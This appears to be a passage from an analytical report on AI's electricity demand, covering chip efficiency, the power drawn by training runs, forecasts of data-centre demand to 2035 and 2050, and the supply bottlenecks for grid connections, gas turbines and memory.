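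A chip uses only about half of the power that a data centre draws to run it. Nvidia's H100 is rated at 700 watts, but its share of the power is 1,275 watts in a server and about 1,500 in a large cluster. Chips also spend much of their time waiting for data, so large training runs typically achieve 30% to 40% of the rated speed. Cooling and other building loads add 10% to 30% at large AI sites. If engineers could remove all these losses, the same electricity would do five or six times as much computing, a one-time gain equal to about six years of ordinary chip progress.

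### Why energy per task falls faster

Energy per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year recently, according to the IEA. Google reported that the energy used by its typical Gemini text prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, to 0.24 watt-hours.

Energy per task falls faster than energy per calculation because better software also reduces the number of calculations. If chips become 35% more energy-efficient in a year and energy per task falls tenfold, the computing capacity needed per task has fallen by a factor of about 7.4. Developers achieve this by training small models to match older large ones, processing many users' requests together, storing results for reuse, and keeping chips busier.

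Such a rate can't last long for any fixed task. Five more years of tenfold annual gains would cut the energy used by Google's text prompt to less than a hundredth of a joule. Even if chips kept improving by 35% a year, that would be enough for only about 55 billion calculations. A model with 100 billion active parameters (the adjustable numbers it uses for each step) needs about 200 billion calculations to write a single token, a piece of text a little shorter than a word. The trend could continue only if far smaller models could do the same job.

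### Power for the largest training runs

Training the largest AI models takes so much power that it shapes data centre design. GPT-4, trained in early 2023, used a cluster that drew 22 megawatts (MW). Two years later, xAI trained Grok 3 on about 100,000 chips in a data centre with a peak power of around 150 MW.

EPRI breaks this growth into three trends. The calculations that go into the largest runs have grown about fourfold a year, the runs have become 26% longer each year, and chips have become 40% more efficient. A longer run spreads the same calculations over more days, so it needs a smaller cluster and less power at any moment:

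$$\frac{4}{1.26\times1.4}\approx 2.27$$

Direct estimates show that the power these runs draw has grown by a factor of 2.1 to 2.2 a year, so the three trends account for this growth well.

The forecast to 2030 is steeper because training runs cannot keep getting longer. A company that trains a model for more than 14 or 15 months would lose to a rival that starts later with better chips and methods and finishes on the same day. Many runs already last about 100 days. EPRI therefore assumes that run length will grow by only 10% to 20% a year. It also assumes that efficiency will improve by 33% to 52% a year and that compute will grow about 4.2-fold a year. Under these assumptions, power grows 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year, and the largest run draws 4 to 16 gigawatts in 2030.

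This method's weakness is that the three trends affect each other. If training runs stop getting longer, companies might accept slower growth in compute instead of building bigger clusters. They might also use more efficient chips to train larger models on the same power. The lower end of the range, which matches the historical trend, therefore seems the safer estimate.

For AI as a whole, EPRI assumed 10 GW of capacity worldwide in 2025 and growth of 60% to 70% a year, or 16 to 17 GW in 2026. Satellite tracking found 17 GW at purpose-built AI sites alone in September 2026, so total capacity has probably grown somewhat faster than EPRI assumed. The computing power of all AI chips has recently grown 3.3-fold a year. With efficiency improving 40% a year, that implies 2.4-fold annual growth in power, far more than the 1.5-fold growth in electricity use at AI-focused sites in 2025. Timing explains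 part of the gap, because a chip that starts running in December uses little electricity that year.

Epoch AI calls the growth of compute the main source of uncertainty beyond 2030. Efficiency has followed a fairly steady trend for decades. Beyond 2030, the largest models would cost hundreds of billions of dollars up front and need more power than the biggest power stations supply. A training run that drew 5 GW in 2030 and kept growing 2.2-fold a year would need as much power in 2038 as the whole world generated on average in 2025. Nobody knows whether larger runs will keep improving models enough to justify their cost, or whether companies will shift more computing from training models to running them.

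EPRI expects fourfold annual growth in compute to end by the 2030s "absent a drastically transformed economy". Even explosive economic growth of 30% a year would probably not sustain it. If companies spent a fixed share of output on their largest cluster and the cost per gigawatt stayed constant, the cluster's power could also grow 30% a year. With chips improving by 35% a year, compute would grow 1.76-fold a year, less than half its present rate. Faster growth would require companies to spend a rising share of output or build more cheaply.

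### Cheaper answers, heavier questions

Data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and AI-focused sites used 50% more, although efficiency gains alone would have sharply reduced AI's electricity use. Part of the growth is rebound, the extra use that follows when a service becomes cheaper or more efficient. People also use AI more because it has improved, and some of that increase would have happened even at the old prices.

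Short text answers need very little electricity. According to the IEA, answering every conventional internet search with simple AI-generated text would use less than 4 TWh a year, compared with about 155 TWh used by AI-focused data centres in 2025. Generating video, reasoning at length, or carrying out a chain of steps as an "agent" can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a text query. If 1% of text queries became tasks that used a thousand times more energy, the total would rise about elevenfold.

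The major AI providers reported that their active users tripled in a year and their revenue grew fivefold. If energy per comparable task fell to a tenth while AI-focused sites used 50% more electricity, the amount of work rose roughly fifteenfold, or fivefold per user. The increase in work done for users may be smaller, because those sites also train models and run experiments, and older, less efficient machines stay in service.

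Price data show a similar pattern. Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) reports that the average price customers pay, weighted by usage, has stayed fairly flat, although the price of a given level of ability has fallen. Customers seem to have moved to better models instead of keeping the savings.

### When demand outruns efficiency

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which people buy more of something when its price falls by 1%. Suppose software improvements let the same chips do $k$ times as many tasks. Each task then needs $1/k$ as much electricity, and its price also falls to $1/k$, because it takes up less chip time. If $\varepsilon$ is the elasticity, people buy $k^{\varepsilon}$ times as many tasks, so total electricity use changes by the factor

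$$k^{\,\varepsilon-1}$$

Efficiency gains raise electricity use when the elasticity is above one, an outcome economists call the Jevons paradox, and lower it when the elasticity is below one. The table shows the effect of a tenfold gain for several estimates of the elasticity.

| Elasticity | Basis | Tasks | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | Market data, larger assumed market | 6 times as many | 40% less |
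| 1.10 | Same data, smaller assumed market | 13 times as many | 26% more |
| 1.42 | Simulation | 26 times as many | 2.6 times as much |

The market estimates come from Lisk (2026), who studied purchases through OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many competing AI models. Whether the estimates fall above or below the threshold depends on the assumed number of potential customers. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, used data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud. They found short-run elasticities just above one and concluded that there is limited scope for a Jevons paradox. The figure of 1.42 comes from a simulated 50% price cut in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026), so it depends on the model's assumptions about customers.

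Real demand could respond less to price than the market estimates suggest, because some customers who respond to a price cut are only switching from a rival model. Over ten or twenty years it could respond much more, because an elasticity measured over months can't include products that nobody has invented yet. Electricity, for example, was first sold mainly for lighting, and many of its largest uses took decades to develop.

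More energy-efficient hardware has a weaker effect on prices. Electricity is only about 7% of the yearly cost of an AI data centre in Epoch AI's cost model. If a new chip improved performance per watt by 35% but cost the same per calculation, the price of computing would fall by less than 2%. With an elasticity of 1.1, people would use about 2% more computing, and electricity use would fall by about 24%. However, a company that can't get a larger grid connection would use better chips to do more computing with the same electricity.

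### The power needs of an automated worker

An elasticity describes small changes in today's market, but transformative AI would do work that people are now paid to do. Another way to estimate demand is to start from the power an AI system needs to do one person's job.

A server with eight H100 chips can perform about 30 quadrillion ($3\times10^{16}$) calculations a second at 8-bit precision, and it draws about 12 kilowatts with its share of other equipment. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that one quadrillion operations a second would plausibly be enough to match the human brain. People work about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so replacing one worker takes an average of 0.23 quadrillion calculations a second:

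$$\frac{12{,}000\ \text{W}}{30}\times 0.23\approx 92\ \text{W}$$

That is about as much power as a human body uses at rest. The table scales it to the world's 3.6 billion workers. The low and high ends of Restrepo's range for the brain, $10^{16}$ and $10^{18}$ operations a second, correspond to the cases with 10 and 1,000 times as much compute.

| Compute per worker | Power per worker | Power for the world's workforce | Electricity per year | Compared with world generation in 2025 |
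|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 92 W | 0.33 TW | 2,900 TWh | 9% |
| 10 times as much | 920 W | 3.3 TW | 29,000 TWh | 90% |
| 1,000 times as much | 92 kW | 330 TW | 2.9 million TWh | 90 times as much |

A terawatt (TW) is a thousand gigawatts. The uncertainty about the brain's computing power therefore means that the electricity needed could range from a modest addition to the world's supply to an impossible one, at least with 2022 chips.

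The central estimate is probably too low for those chips. The 30 quadrillion figure appears to count a mode in which the chip skips multiplications by zero, and the ordinary rating is about half as high. If the chips also achieved only 35% of the ordinary rating, as in training, each worker would need about 500 watts and the whole workforce would need about half of the electricity generated in 2025. Newer chips reduce these figures, and so would software that did a job with fewer operations than a brain, which may be possible for many jobs. A pocket calculator already replaces a great deal of mental arithmetic using almost no energy.

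Automating physical work would also take power to run robots. A humanoid robot might draw about one kilowatt and do the work of four people by running almost around the clock, which is 250 watts per worker replaced. If half of the world's workers did physical jobs, the robots replacing them would use about 0.45 TW, more than the central estimate for all the computing.

Demand could exceed the 3.6 billion workers in the calculation. At $40 billion per gigawatt, 92 watts of data-centre capacity costs about $3,700, and a year's electricity costs about $80 at ten cents a kilowatt-hour. The average worker earns roughly $14,000 a year. If AI could do a person's job at that cost, companies would profit from running many more AI workers than there are people, until the value of an extra one fell to its cost. They could also give each AI worker ten times as much compute to consider a problem for longer,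 as developers already do with reasoning models.

In Restrepo's long-run result, output grows at the same rate as compute, so the number of machine workers keeps rising for as long as the economy grows. Starting from 0.33 TW, growth of 30% a year would require as much electricity as the world generated in 2025 within about nine years, unless chips kept improving.

### How far chips can improve

Chips can't keep improving forever. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate the ceiling for CMOS, the transistor technology in almost all of today's processors. They start from Landauer's principle, a result in physics which holds that erasing one bit of information must release at least a certain amount of heat:

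$$E \ge k_B T \ln 2$$

Here $T$ is temperature in kelvins and $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature the minimum is about $2.9\times10^{-21}$ joules. Ho and colleagues give $4\times10^{-21}$ joules, which seems to leave out the factor $\ln 2$, but the difference is tiny compared with their other uncertainties.

A transistor that used so little energy would make constant errors, because heat would randomly flip its bits. Reliable switching takes perhaps ten to a hundred times more energy. Ho and colleagues then count the transistors that must switch for each calculation. A circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers needs about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch at any time, so the minimum is around 30. Real chips also need control circuits, which could raise the number to 3,000. Combining the two ranges gives a midpoint of about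 $1.9\times10^{16}$ calculations per joule, counting only the energy used for switching.

Moving data lowers the limit on efficiency further. Every signal charges a wire, which takes energy that depends on the wire's length and the square of the voltage. Transistors have shrunk for decades, but the energy needed to charge a centimetre of wire at a given voltage has hardly changed, and better insulation could reduce it by at most about four times. Sending one bit across a modern chip takes around four times as much energy as a 16-bit calculation. After including wires and leakage current, Ho and colleagues put the limit at $4.7\times10^{15}$ calculations per joule, roughly 200 times the efficiency of processors in 2023. EPRI gives the range as 50 to 1,000 times.

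At constant rates of improvement from 2023, chips would reach the limit in these years:

| Possible improvement on 2023 chips | At 30% a year | At 40% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50 times | 2038 | 2035 |
| 200 times | 2043 | 2039 |
| 1,000 times | 2049 | 2044 |

Improvements in the energy efficiency of computers would probably slow before then. Efficiency rose by about 55% a year from 1950 to 2000 and has risen by about 30% a year since. The last doublings could be much harder to achieve than the early ones.

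The limit applies to one way of building chips. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing information, but engineers could in theory design reversible circuits that erase very little and recover most of their energy. Ho and colleagues leave out such designs because they would require major changes to how chips work. Optical connections between chips could reduce the energy used to move data sooner, and companies have begun to produce them for networking equipment.

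If the whole data centre became 200 times as efficient, running as many AI workers as there are people in today's workforce would take about 17 GW instead of 3.3 TW in the case with ten times the central compute. That is about the capacity of today's purpose-built AI sites. The 1,000-times case would still take 1.7 TW, or 45% of the electricity generated in 2025. With efficiency at its limit, total demand would depend mostly on how many AI workers people wanted to run. If that number grew by 30% a year, the power needed would double every 2.6 years.

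## Forecasts and energy models: data-centre electricity to 2035 and 2050

Official forecasters project data-centre electricity use by extending forward what companies have ordered and begun to build, usually only to 2035. They don't try to estimate how many AI workers people will want. A few economists study the wider effects by adding AI to existing models of the energy system or the world economy. Their results depend heavily on how fast they allow the economy to grow, and none allows explosive growth.

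### The main forecasts

In April 2026 the IEA expected data centres worldwide to use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of all electricity. By November, in the *World Energy Outlook 2026*, it expected 1,000 TWh, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). AI-focused sites account for about three-quarters of the increase. The November figure comes from the Stated Policies Scenario, which reflects current and announced government policies.

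In April 2025 the IEA published several cases for data-centre electricity use in 2035, which differ in how fast people take up AI, how quickly models and chips become more efficient, and how soon the energy industry clears its bottlenecks. The base case reached about 1,200 TWh. PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to ‘more than double’ by 2030* reports that the highest case, Lift-Off, was 45% above that, or about 4.4% of world electricity demand. A year later the agency said its central projection was still close to the 2025 path.

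Shortages of chips and power equipment have made the IEA doubt the fastest growth before 2030. But its *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* raises the prospect of an "even higher upside case after 2030" if investment relieves those shortages and people quickly take up energy-intensive uses such as agents.

*Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026), by Bloomberg's energy research arm, BloombergNEF, forecasts that data centres will use 2,354 TWh worldwide in 2035. That is 7% of electricity demand and about twice the IEA's base case. Bloomberg Philanthropies commissioned the report. BloombergNEF's analysts also forecast 194 GW of data-centre demand in the United States in 2035, according to Hindustan Times' *AI boom could make data centers consume 20% of US electricity*. The table also includes a projection for 2050 from *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues,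 2026), which uses a model of the American energy system.

| Forecast | Area | 2030 | 2035 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, April 2025, base case | World | 945 TWh | 1,200 TWh | |
| IEA, April 2025, Lift-Off case | World | about 1,250 TWh | about 1,740 TWh | |
| IEA, April 2026, central projection | World | 950 TWh | close to the 2025 base case | |
| IEA, November 2026, Stated Policies | World | 1,000 TWh | | |
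| BloombergNEF, November 2026 | World | | 2,354 TWh | |
| BloombergNEF, December 2025 | United States | | 106 GW | |
| BloombergNEF, July 2026 | United States | 12% of US electricity | 194 GW, or 20% of US electricity | |
| Kim and colleagues, 2026, baseline | United States, AI only | 420 TWh | | 830 TWh |

The IEA and BloombergNEF mainly disagree about when growth will slow. If data centres' electricity use kept growing at its 2025 rate of 17% a year, it would reach about 2,330 TWh in 2035, almost exactly BloombergNEF's figure. The IEA projects growth of about 14% a year until 2030 and then about 5% a year until 2035.

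BloombergNEF's path to 2,354 TWh would require about 560 GW of data centres at the 2025 average capacity factor of 48%. At the costs in the spending scenarios, expanding to that level from 240 GW in 2030 would require companies to spend about 3% of world output on computing from 2031 to 2035, five times the present share.

Data-centre operators could spend less if they kept their machines busier, and BloombergNEF's figures for the United States suggest it expects them to. Those figures are 194 GW of data-centre capacity and a 20% share of electricity use. The country now uses roughly 4,200 TWh a year, 5.9% of it in data centres. If other uses didn't grow, data centres would have to use about 990 TWh to reach a 20% share, which means a capacity factor of at least 58%. If data centres worldwide ran at 58%, the necessary spending would fall to about 2.3% of output.

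### What the revisions say about reliability

BloombergNEF's 2035 forecast for US data centres rose by 83% in seven months, from 106 GW to 194 GW. TechSpot's *Data centers on track to consume 20% of US power by 2035* (2026) attributes the rise mainly to a surge in planned AI facilities. EPRI has also more than doubled its 2024 forecast, and S&P raised its own by more than a third between October and April, according to Dir.bg's *Центровете за данни ще използват една пета от електроенергията на САЩ*. The IEA's figure for 2030 has risen by only about 6% since April 2025.

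Forecasters who used all available information would revise their figures down about as often as up, because their forecasts would already include any change they could predict. A long run of increases suggests that they were slow to believe in the boom, which makes another increase somewhat more likely than a cut.

The increases are weaker evidence than they seem, because forecasters who track planned projects rely largely on the same announcements, and many of those projects will never be built. When Ohio Power, an American utility, introduced a tariff requiring large customers to commit money in advance, its list of planned projects shrank from more than 30 GW to 13 GW, according to BloombergNEF. Lists of projects for the 2030s also reflect investors' hopes in 2026, and a slump could shrink them as quickly as they grew during the boom.

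Extrapolating from periods of fast growth can be misleading. Data centres' electricity use doubled between 2000 and 2005 and again between 2017 and 2022, but it grew far more slowly in between, as efficiency kept up with demand. A forecast that extended the 2000–2005 trend would have shown consumption quadrupling between 2005 and 2015.

Hindustan Times reports that Goldman Sachs expects American data centres' power use to rise from 31 GW in 2025 to 66 GW in 2027. That is an increase of about 17 GW a year, but the American grid has never connected more than 7.1 GW of data centres in a year. For the forecast to hold, companies would have to generate much of the rest on site.

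Press reports also disagree about what one of BloombergNEF's July figures, 1,935 TWh, refers to. Dir.bg describes it as the extra demand from new data centres by 2033, but TechSpot describes it as the total for all data centres. The total is more plausible, because adding 1,935 TWh to the 485 TWh that data centres used in 2025 would put consumption in 2033 above BloombergNEF's November forecast for 2035.

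### Data centres within total demand

These disagreements matter less for the world's power supply than for places with many data centres. The IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2025* projects that total electricity demand will grow by about 10,000 TWh by 2035, according to POWER's *The Age of Electricity and 5 Other Forces*. Data centres would account for about 7% of that increase under the IEA's base case and 19% under BloombergNEF's forecast. Most of the rest would come from factories, appliances, air conditioners and electric vehicles.

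Forecasts of total electricity demand also change a lot. Latitude Media reports that the IEA's 2024 outlook was 2,200 TWh higher than the previous year's. That revision was almost as large as BloombergNEF's forecast for all data-centre electricity use in 2035. The 2024 outlook did not treat data centres as the main driver of growth.

For 2050, the same outlook projected total demand of about 50,000 TWh in its base case and 66,000 TWh in a scenario that limits global warming to 1.5 degrees. The 2026 edition projects that electricity use will nearly double by 2050, according to Industrial Info Resources' *IEA Report*. Doubling the 28,600 TWh used worldwide in 2025 would give about 57,000 TWh.

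The IEA's investment figures imply spending of about $1.4 trillion a year on data centres after 2030, which gives some indication of how much electricity it expects them to use. If keeping each gigawatt in service costs $5 billion a year, that spending would sustain about 280 GW, which would use about 1,200 TWh a year. The true figure could be well above that, because ordinary servers cost less than AI chips. Even so, the spending suggests that the IEA expects data centres to grow quite slowly after the early 2030s.

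### AI in a model of the energy system

The Global Change Analysis Model (GCAM) simulates how incomes, energy prices, fuels, land use and emissions affect one another over decades. It had no separate place for AI until Kim and colleagues, a team at the South Korean university KAIST, added a sector that uses electricity to supply computation to the American economy. Its electricity use is

$$E(t) = S(t)\times\gamma(t)$$

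where $S$ is the computation that AI performs in a year and $\gamma$ is the electricity needed per unit of computation, including cooling and other overheads. The team did not feed in a forecast for $S$. In outline, the model calculates it from income $Y$ and the price of AI services $P$:

$$S \propto Y^{\eta}\,P^{-\varepsilon}$$

The baseline sets the income elasticity of AI use, $\eta$, at 2.5, so a 1% rise in income increases AI use by 2.5%. It sets the price elasticity, $\varepsilon$, at 0.7 and assumes that the energy used per computation stays constant.

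In that baseline, AI uses about 420 TWh in the United States in 2030 and 830 TWh in 2050, about 10% of the country's electricity. Since energy per computation is constant, computation also doubles in those twenty years. By comparison, the computing power of the world's AI chips has recently more than tripled every year. With an income elasticity of 2.5 and steady prices, computation would double in twenty years if income grew only about 1.4% a year, slower than the American economy has usually grown.

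Kim and colleagues then model efficiency improvements. In the Rapid case, computing performance doubles every 2.34 years until 2035, or about 34% a year. In the Slow case, it rises by about 180% per decade, or 11% a year. The Rapid case reduces electricity use so much that the team calls the result implausible and treats it only as a stress test.

But 34% a year is close to the rate at which leading AI chips have improved, and AI-focused data centres still used 50% more electricity in 2025. The implausible result therefore suggests that the model underestimates growth in demand. Income growth explains little of the recent boom, which came much more from better AI models, new products and investors who pay for computing before it earns a profit. The baseline gives a reasonable figure for 2030 partly because it leaves out both this growth and the efficiency gains that offset some of it. The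 two omissions may not keep cancelling out until 2050.

Changing the price elasticity from 0.2 to 1.2 changes electricity use by no more than 5%. The effect is small because electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing, so a 10% rise in the electricity price would reduce AI use by only about 0.5%. Income elasticity has a much larger effect. Raising it from 2.5 to 3.5 increases mid-century electricity use by about 150%, to roughly 2,100 TWh.

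Nobody has measured how AI use responds to income over decades. Kim and colleagues took their range from studies of similar services, which gave income elasticities of 1.6 to 2.0. Their baseline uses 2.5, although they describe values up to 2.5 as representing more aggressive adoption.

### What faster growth would do in that model

The paper presents its scenarios as relevant to an economy that already has artificial general intelligence, but its baseline has slow income growth, and none of its scenarios has AI speeding that growth up. The table uses the demand equation to estimate roughly how much AI's electricity use would change each year if AI did speed up income growth, assuming an income elasticity of 2.5 and steady prices.

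| Economic growth | No efficiency gains | Slow gains (11% a year) | Rapid gains (34% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | +5% | −5% | −22% |
| 10% a year | +27% | +14% | −6% |
| 30% a year | +93% | +74% | +43% |

At ordinary growth rates, whether electricity use rises or falls depends on how fast efficiency improves. At 30% growth, it rises in every case, and it doubles in about two years even with rapid efficiency gains.

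Growth like that could not last, because with steady prices, spending on AI computing would rise by 93% a year while the economy grew by 30%. It would go from 0.6% of output today to all of it in about thirteen years. The income elasticity would have to fall towards one as computing took a larger share of spending. At an elasticity of one and 30% economic growth, electricity use would rise by 17% a year with slow efficiency gains and fall by about 3% a year with rapid ones. The model's result for 2050 would then depend on when computing's share of spending stopped rising, which cannot be determined from the elasticities of past internet services.

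### The IMF's model of prices and industries

*Power Hungry* (Bogmans, Gomez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) uses the International Monetary Fund's IMF-ENV model to study how data centres affect electricity prices and carbon emissions. The model divides the world into regions and industries and finds the prices at which supply matches demand in all of them.

The modellers start with forecasts of data-centre power demand from the consulting firm McKinsey and the bank JP Morgan. In these forecasts, demand grows from 2024 to 2030 by 22% a year in the United States, 13% in Europe and 10% in China. At 22% a year, American demand would more than triple. They then raise the productivity of the information technology industry in the model until the industry's power use matches the forecasts. Prices in the model determine how other industries, power companies and fuel suppliers respond.

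American electricity prices rise by 0.9% if governments subsidise renewable energy and nothing delays construction, and by 8.6% if renewable capacity grows no faster than it has in the past and companies invest less in power lines. Even the larger increase would hardly reduce AI use in GCAM. It would mainly affect households and other industries. Under current policies, American carbon emissions rise by 5.5% and global emissions by 1.2%.

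Bogmans and colleagues also found that electricity rose from 0.8% to 1.6% of total costs at large technology companies between 2019 and 2023. Companies that only run data centres spend 13% to 15% of their costs on electricity. They mostly rent out space and power to customers who supply their own servers, so a rise in electricity prices would affect them much more than a company like Google.

The IMF model takes the power forecasts as inputs, so it can't test whether they are right. It also can't produce explosive growth, because the team chose to model the production of AI services but not their use in other industries, and the simulations end in 2030. Bogmans and colleagues call their approach more empirically grounded than GATE, where growth can reach 30% a year, because theirs uses historical data and IMF projections. That is an advantage for estimating electricity prices in the late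 2020s, but less of one for the 2040s, because there are no historical data from an economy in which machines did most of the work.

### How much energy would AI-driven growth use?

The IEA worked with the OECD to estimate how much energy demand AI-driven growth would add outside data centres. They started from the productivity gains that AI might bring to individual tasks, combined these into an overall gain in GDP, and calculated how the extra GDP would change energy use. They estimated that this growth would raise world energy demand in 2035 by 1% to 4%.

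The agency argues that energy use rises less than output because most of the gains go to knowledge-intensive services and rich countries. A law firm that uses software to handle twice as many cases needs little extra steel, cement or diesel, and its lawyers still work in the same heated offices. People in rich countries already have houses, roads and cars, so they spend more of any extra income on things like health care and entertainment.

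The published ranges alone don't show that energy demand would rise much less than output. In the OECD estimates that the agency used, AI raises world output by 1.3% to 3.8%, almost the same as the range for energy. The comparison is rough because the two ends of each range may come from different cases, and rounding matters a lot at the lower end.

The indirect effect, 1% to 4% of world energy demand, would be about 1,200 to 4,800 TWh. This conversion uses the IEA's figure of 13 exajoules for 3% of the energy that the world's consumers use. Data centres themselves would use about 1,200 TWh in 2035 in the agency's base case, so the indirect effect is at least as large, though much of it would be fuel for vehicles and factories. The agency also estimates that known uses of AI, such as running industrial processes more efficiently, could save 13 exajoules by 2035 if companies adopted them widely.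 It concludes that energy policy and technology will affect demand much more than AI-driven growth will.

Economic output is more closely linked to electricity demand than to total energy demand, and that link matters more to people who plan power stations. Electricity demand has grown by nearly 3% a year over the past decade, almost twice as fast as energy demand, POWER reports. The IEA expects it to grow by 3.6% a year from 2026 to 2030, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. That is slightly faster than the world economy usually grows, because drivers, households and factories are switching from fuel to electricity.

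### If AI also expands manufacturing

The agency's argument depends on which sectors grow. Manufacturing produces roughly a sixth of world output and uses roughly two-fifths of the energy, while services produce roughly two-thirds of output and use roughly a tenth of the energy. A dollar of manufacturing output therefore takes about 2.4 times the average amount of energy, and a dollar of services about 0.15 times.

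The table applies these ratios to two cases. In the first, AI raises world output by 3.8%, the top of the OECD's range. In the second, output grows by 30% a year for ten years and ends nearly fourteen times as large.

| Where the extra output comes from | Energy use if output rises 3.8% | Energy use after ten years of 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Services only | +0.6% | 2.9 times as much |
| One-sixth manufacturing, the rest services | +2.0% | 7.7 times as much |
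| Half manufacturing, half services | +4.8% | 17 times as much |

For the small rise in output, the mix changes the result by about four percentage points. That would matter to energy companies but would not change the agency's conclusion that policy matters more. With explosive growth, even the services-only case nearly triples world energy use in a decade. The increase of about 230,000 TWh would be roughly a hundred times what BloombergNEF expects data centres to use in 2035. If energy efficiency kept improving at its recent pace of about 1.4% a year, the figures in the last column would fall by only about 13%.

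The services-only case is also the least likely one at that speed. Building more data centres requires manufacturing chips, transformers, cooling equipment and steel. Robots, and the power stations to supply all of this, would require still more manufacturing. The IEA's reasoning works for an economy in which AI helps office workers, but in the models with 30% annual growth, much of the extra output is machinery that makes more machinery.

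## Observation: how fast power supply is being built

Tom's Hardware reports that some of the largest data centres take one to five years to build, about as long as a wind or solar farm. The equipment that supplies their power often takes longer to arrive. The IEA expects these delays to last several years, according to Portfolio's *Nagy pofonba szaladhat bele az AI-szektor* (2026).

### What developers are waiting for

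The table lists the main shortages. The waiting times come from the IEA, except the one for transmission lines, which Tom's Hardware reports.

| What is scarce | Present wait | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | Five to ten years in many places | Permits, studies and full networks |
| New transmission line | Three to five times as long as a solar or wind farm | Permits and land |
| Gas turbine | About five years | Factory capacity |
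| Transformer | Two to three years | Factory capacity |
| High-bandwidth memory | Shortage until at least late 2027 | Factory capacity |
| Advanced chip packaging | Shortage since 2025 | Factory capacity |

Before connecting a large customer, a grid company studies whether nearby lines and substations can carry the extra load safely and what it would have to upgrade. It runs these studies for every applicant, including those who will never build. In Texas, large customers, about three-quarters of them data centres, were requesting 63 GW in December 2024 and more than 230 GW in January 2026, compared with the state's record peak demand of 85 GW. Grid companies can shorten the queue fairly quickly by demanding larger deposits and connecting whoever is ready first, though this doesn't help where the lines are already full. A rule of this kind more than halved Ohio Power's list of projects.

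New power lines are hard to build quickly, because a company needs permission from every authority along the route and usually from many landowners. Extra money pays for steel and crews but does much less to speed up the permit hearings.

The supply of gas turbines is limited mainly by factory capacity. The IEA says the leading manufacturers can make 50 to 60 GW a year, while orders for gas plants reached 130 GW in 2025, the most in 25 years, as Gabbatiss (2026) reports in *AI boom means US is now 'investing more' in fossil-fuel power*. At that capacity, the 2025 orders would take more than two years to fill. Manufacturers are enlarging existing factories but plan few new ones, according to *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter post by a reviewer of the agency's 2025 study. They have reason for caution, since a rush of American orders around 2000 ended in a collapse.

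Data centres cause only part of this shortage. Buyers outside the United States placed nearly 60% of the 2025 turbine orders, mostly for purposes other than data centres. American buyers ordered about 54 GW. The IEA could link a tenth of that directly to data centres and another 24 GW to states with many data centres. A slump in AI would therefore shorten the wait for turbines but probably wouldn't end it.

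Transformers change the voltage of electricity between power lines and the buildings they serve. Transformer manufacturers also need time to expand, though about half as long.

Shortages of memory and chip packaging also limit the supply of AI servers. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds them data quickly and takes three times as much factory capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory. Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026. A new chip factory takes about two years to bring into operation, and analysts cited by the IEA think memory makers can supply enough for at most 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027. Packaging, the last step in making a chip, puts the silicon in a casing that supplies power and removes heat. Packaging also depends on factories, so a couple of years of investment should relieve that shortage.

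The memory limit looks severe next to the spending scenarios for the 2030s. Even in the smallest, with 3% economic growth and 2% of output spent on computing, spending would cover about 80 GW of data-centre equipment a year, including replacements. The memory limit of 25 GW of servers a year equals roughly 30 GW of data centre with cooling, so memory output would have to nearly triple. The largest scenario would need about thirty times as much, unless future servers used less memory per watt.

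In all six cases, permits and factory capacity limit the pace of construction more than physics does. For example, a power line overheats if it carries too much current, but engineers know how to build a second line.

### Gas plants beside the data centre

Many American developers plan to avoid the grid queue by generating their own power. In August 2026, developers planned about 180 GW of gas-fired capacity for data centres in the United States, 11 GW in Canada and 4 GW in the rest of the world, according to Portfolio. The US total is more than three years of output from the leading turbine factories, although some projects will use piston engines or fuel cells instead. Most of this US capacity will probably not start running until the 2030s because of the wait for turbines.

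A site without a grid connection also needs more generators than its demand suggests. Data centres usually aim to have power at least 99.999% of the time, while a single gas turbine is available for only 85% to 95% of the year. Suppose a one-gigawatt site needs ten turbines of 100 MW and buys $s$ spares. If each turbine is out of service for a share $q$ of the time, independently of the others, the site is short of power for this share of the year:

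$$\sum_{k=s+1}^{10+s}\binom{10+s}{k}\,q^{k}(1-q)^{10+s-k}$$

With $q$ at 5% and no spares, the site would be short of power 40% of the time. Three spares cut the shortage to about 27 hours a year, and five cut it to about half an hour. With $q$ at 15%, cutting it to about half an hour takes ten spares. The IEA reaches a similar answer with a fuller model and advises building 30% to 70% more capacity than the site needs. Extra turbines don't protect against a gas pipeline failure, which would stop all of them at once.

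Idle spare turbines add to the cost of on-site gas power. The IEA estimates that this power costs more than the $60 per megawatt-hour that large industrial users pay in the cheapest American states, and $180 to $220 if the turbines are unreliable. In Europe it costs $190 to $300, which is one reason almost all these projects are American. Owners of AI chips can still afford these prices. The IEA assumes that turbines of this size cost $2,000 per kilowatt, so 1.5 GW would cost $3 billion, compared with roughly $40 billion for the data centre.

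TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* reports that Anthropic is investing $3.4 billion in on-site gas turbines. At the same assumed price, this amount would buy about 1.7 GW of turbines, enough for a data centre of 1 to 1.3 GW.

The agency expects on-site gas to supply only a small part of new demand this decade. It projects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas generators worldwide by 2030, which could serve 9 to 20 GW of data centres after setting aside spare units. In the United States, on-site gas would cover 6% to 13% of the growth in capacity.

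### Batteries, reactors and flexible connections

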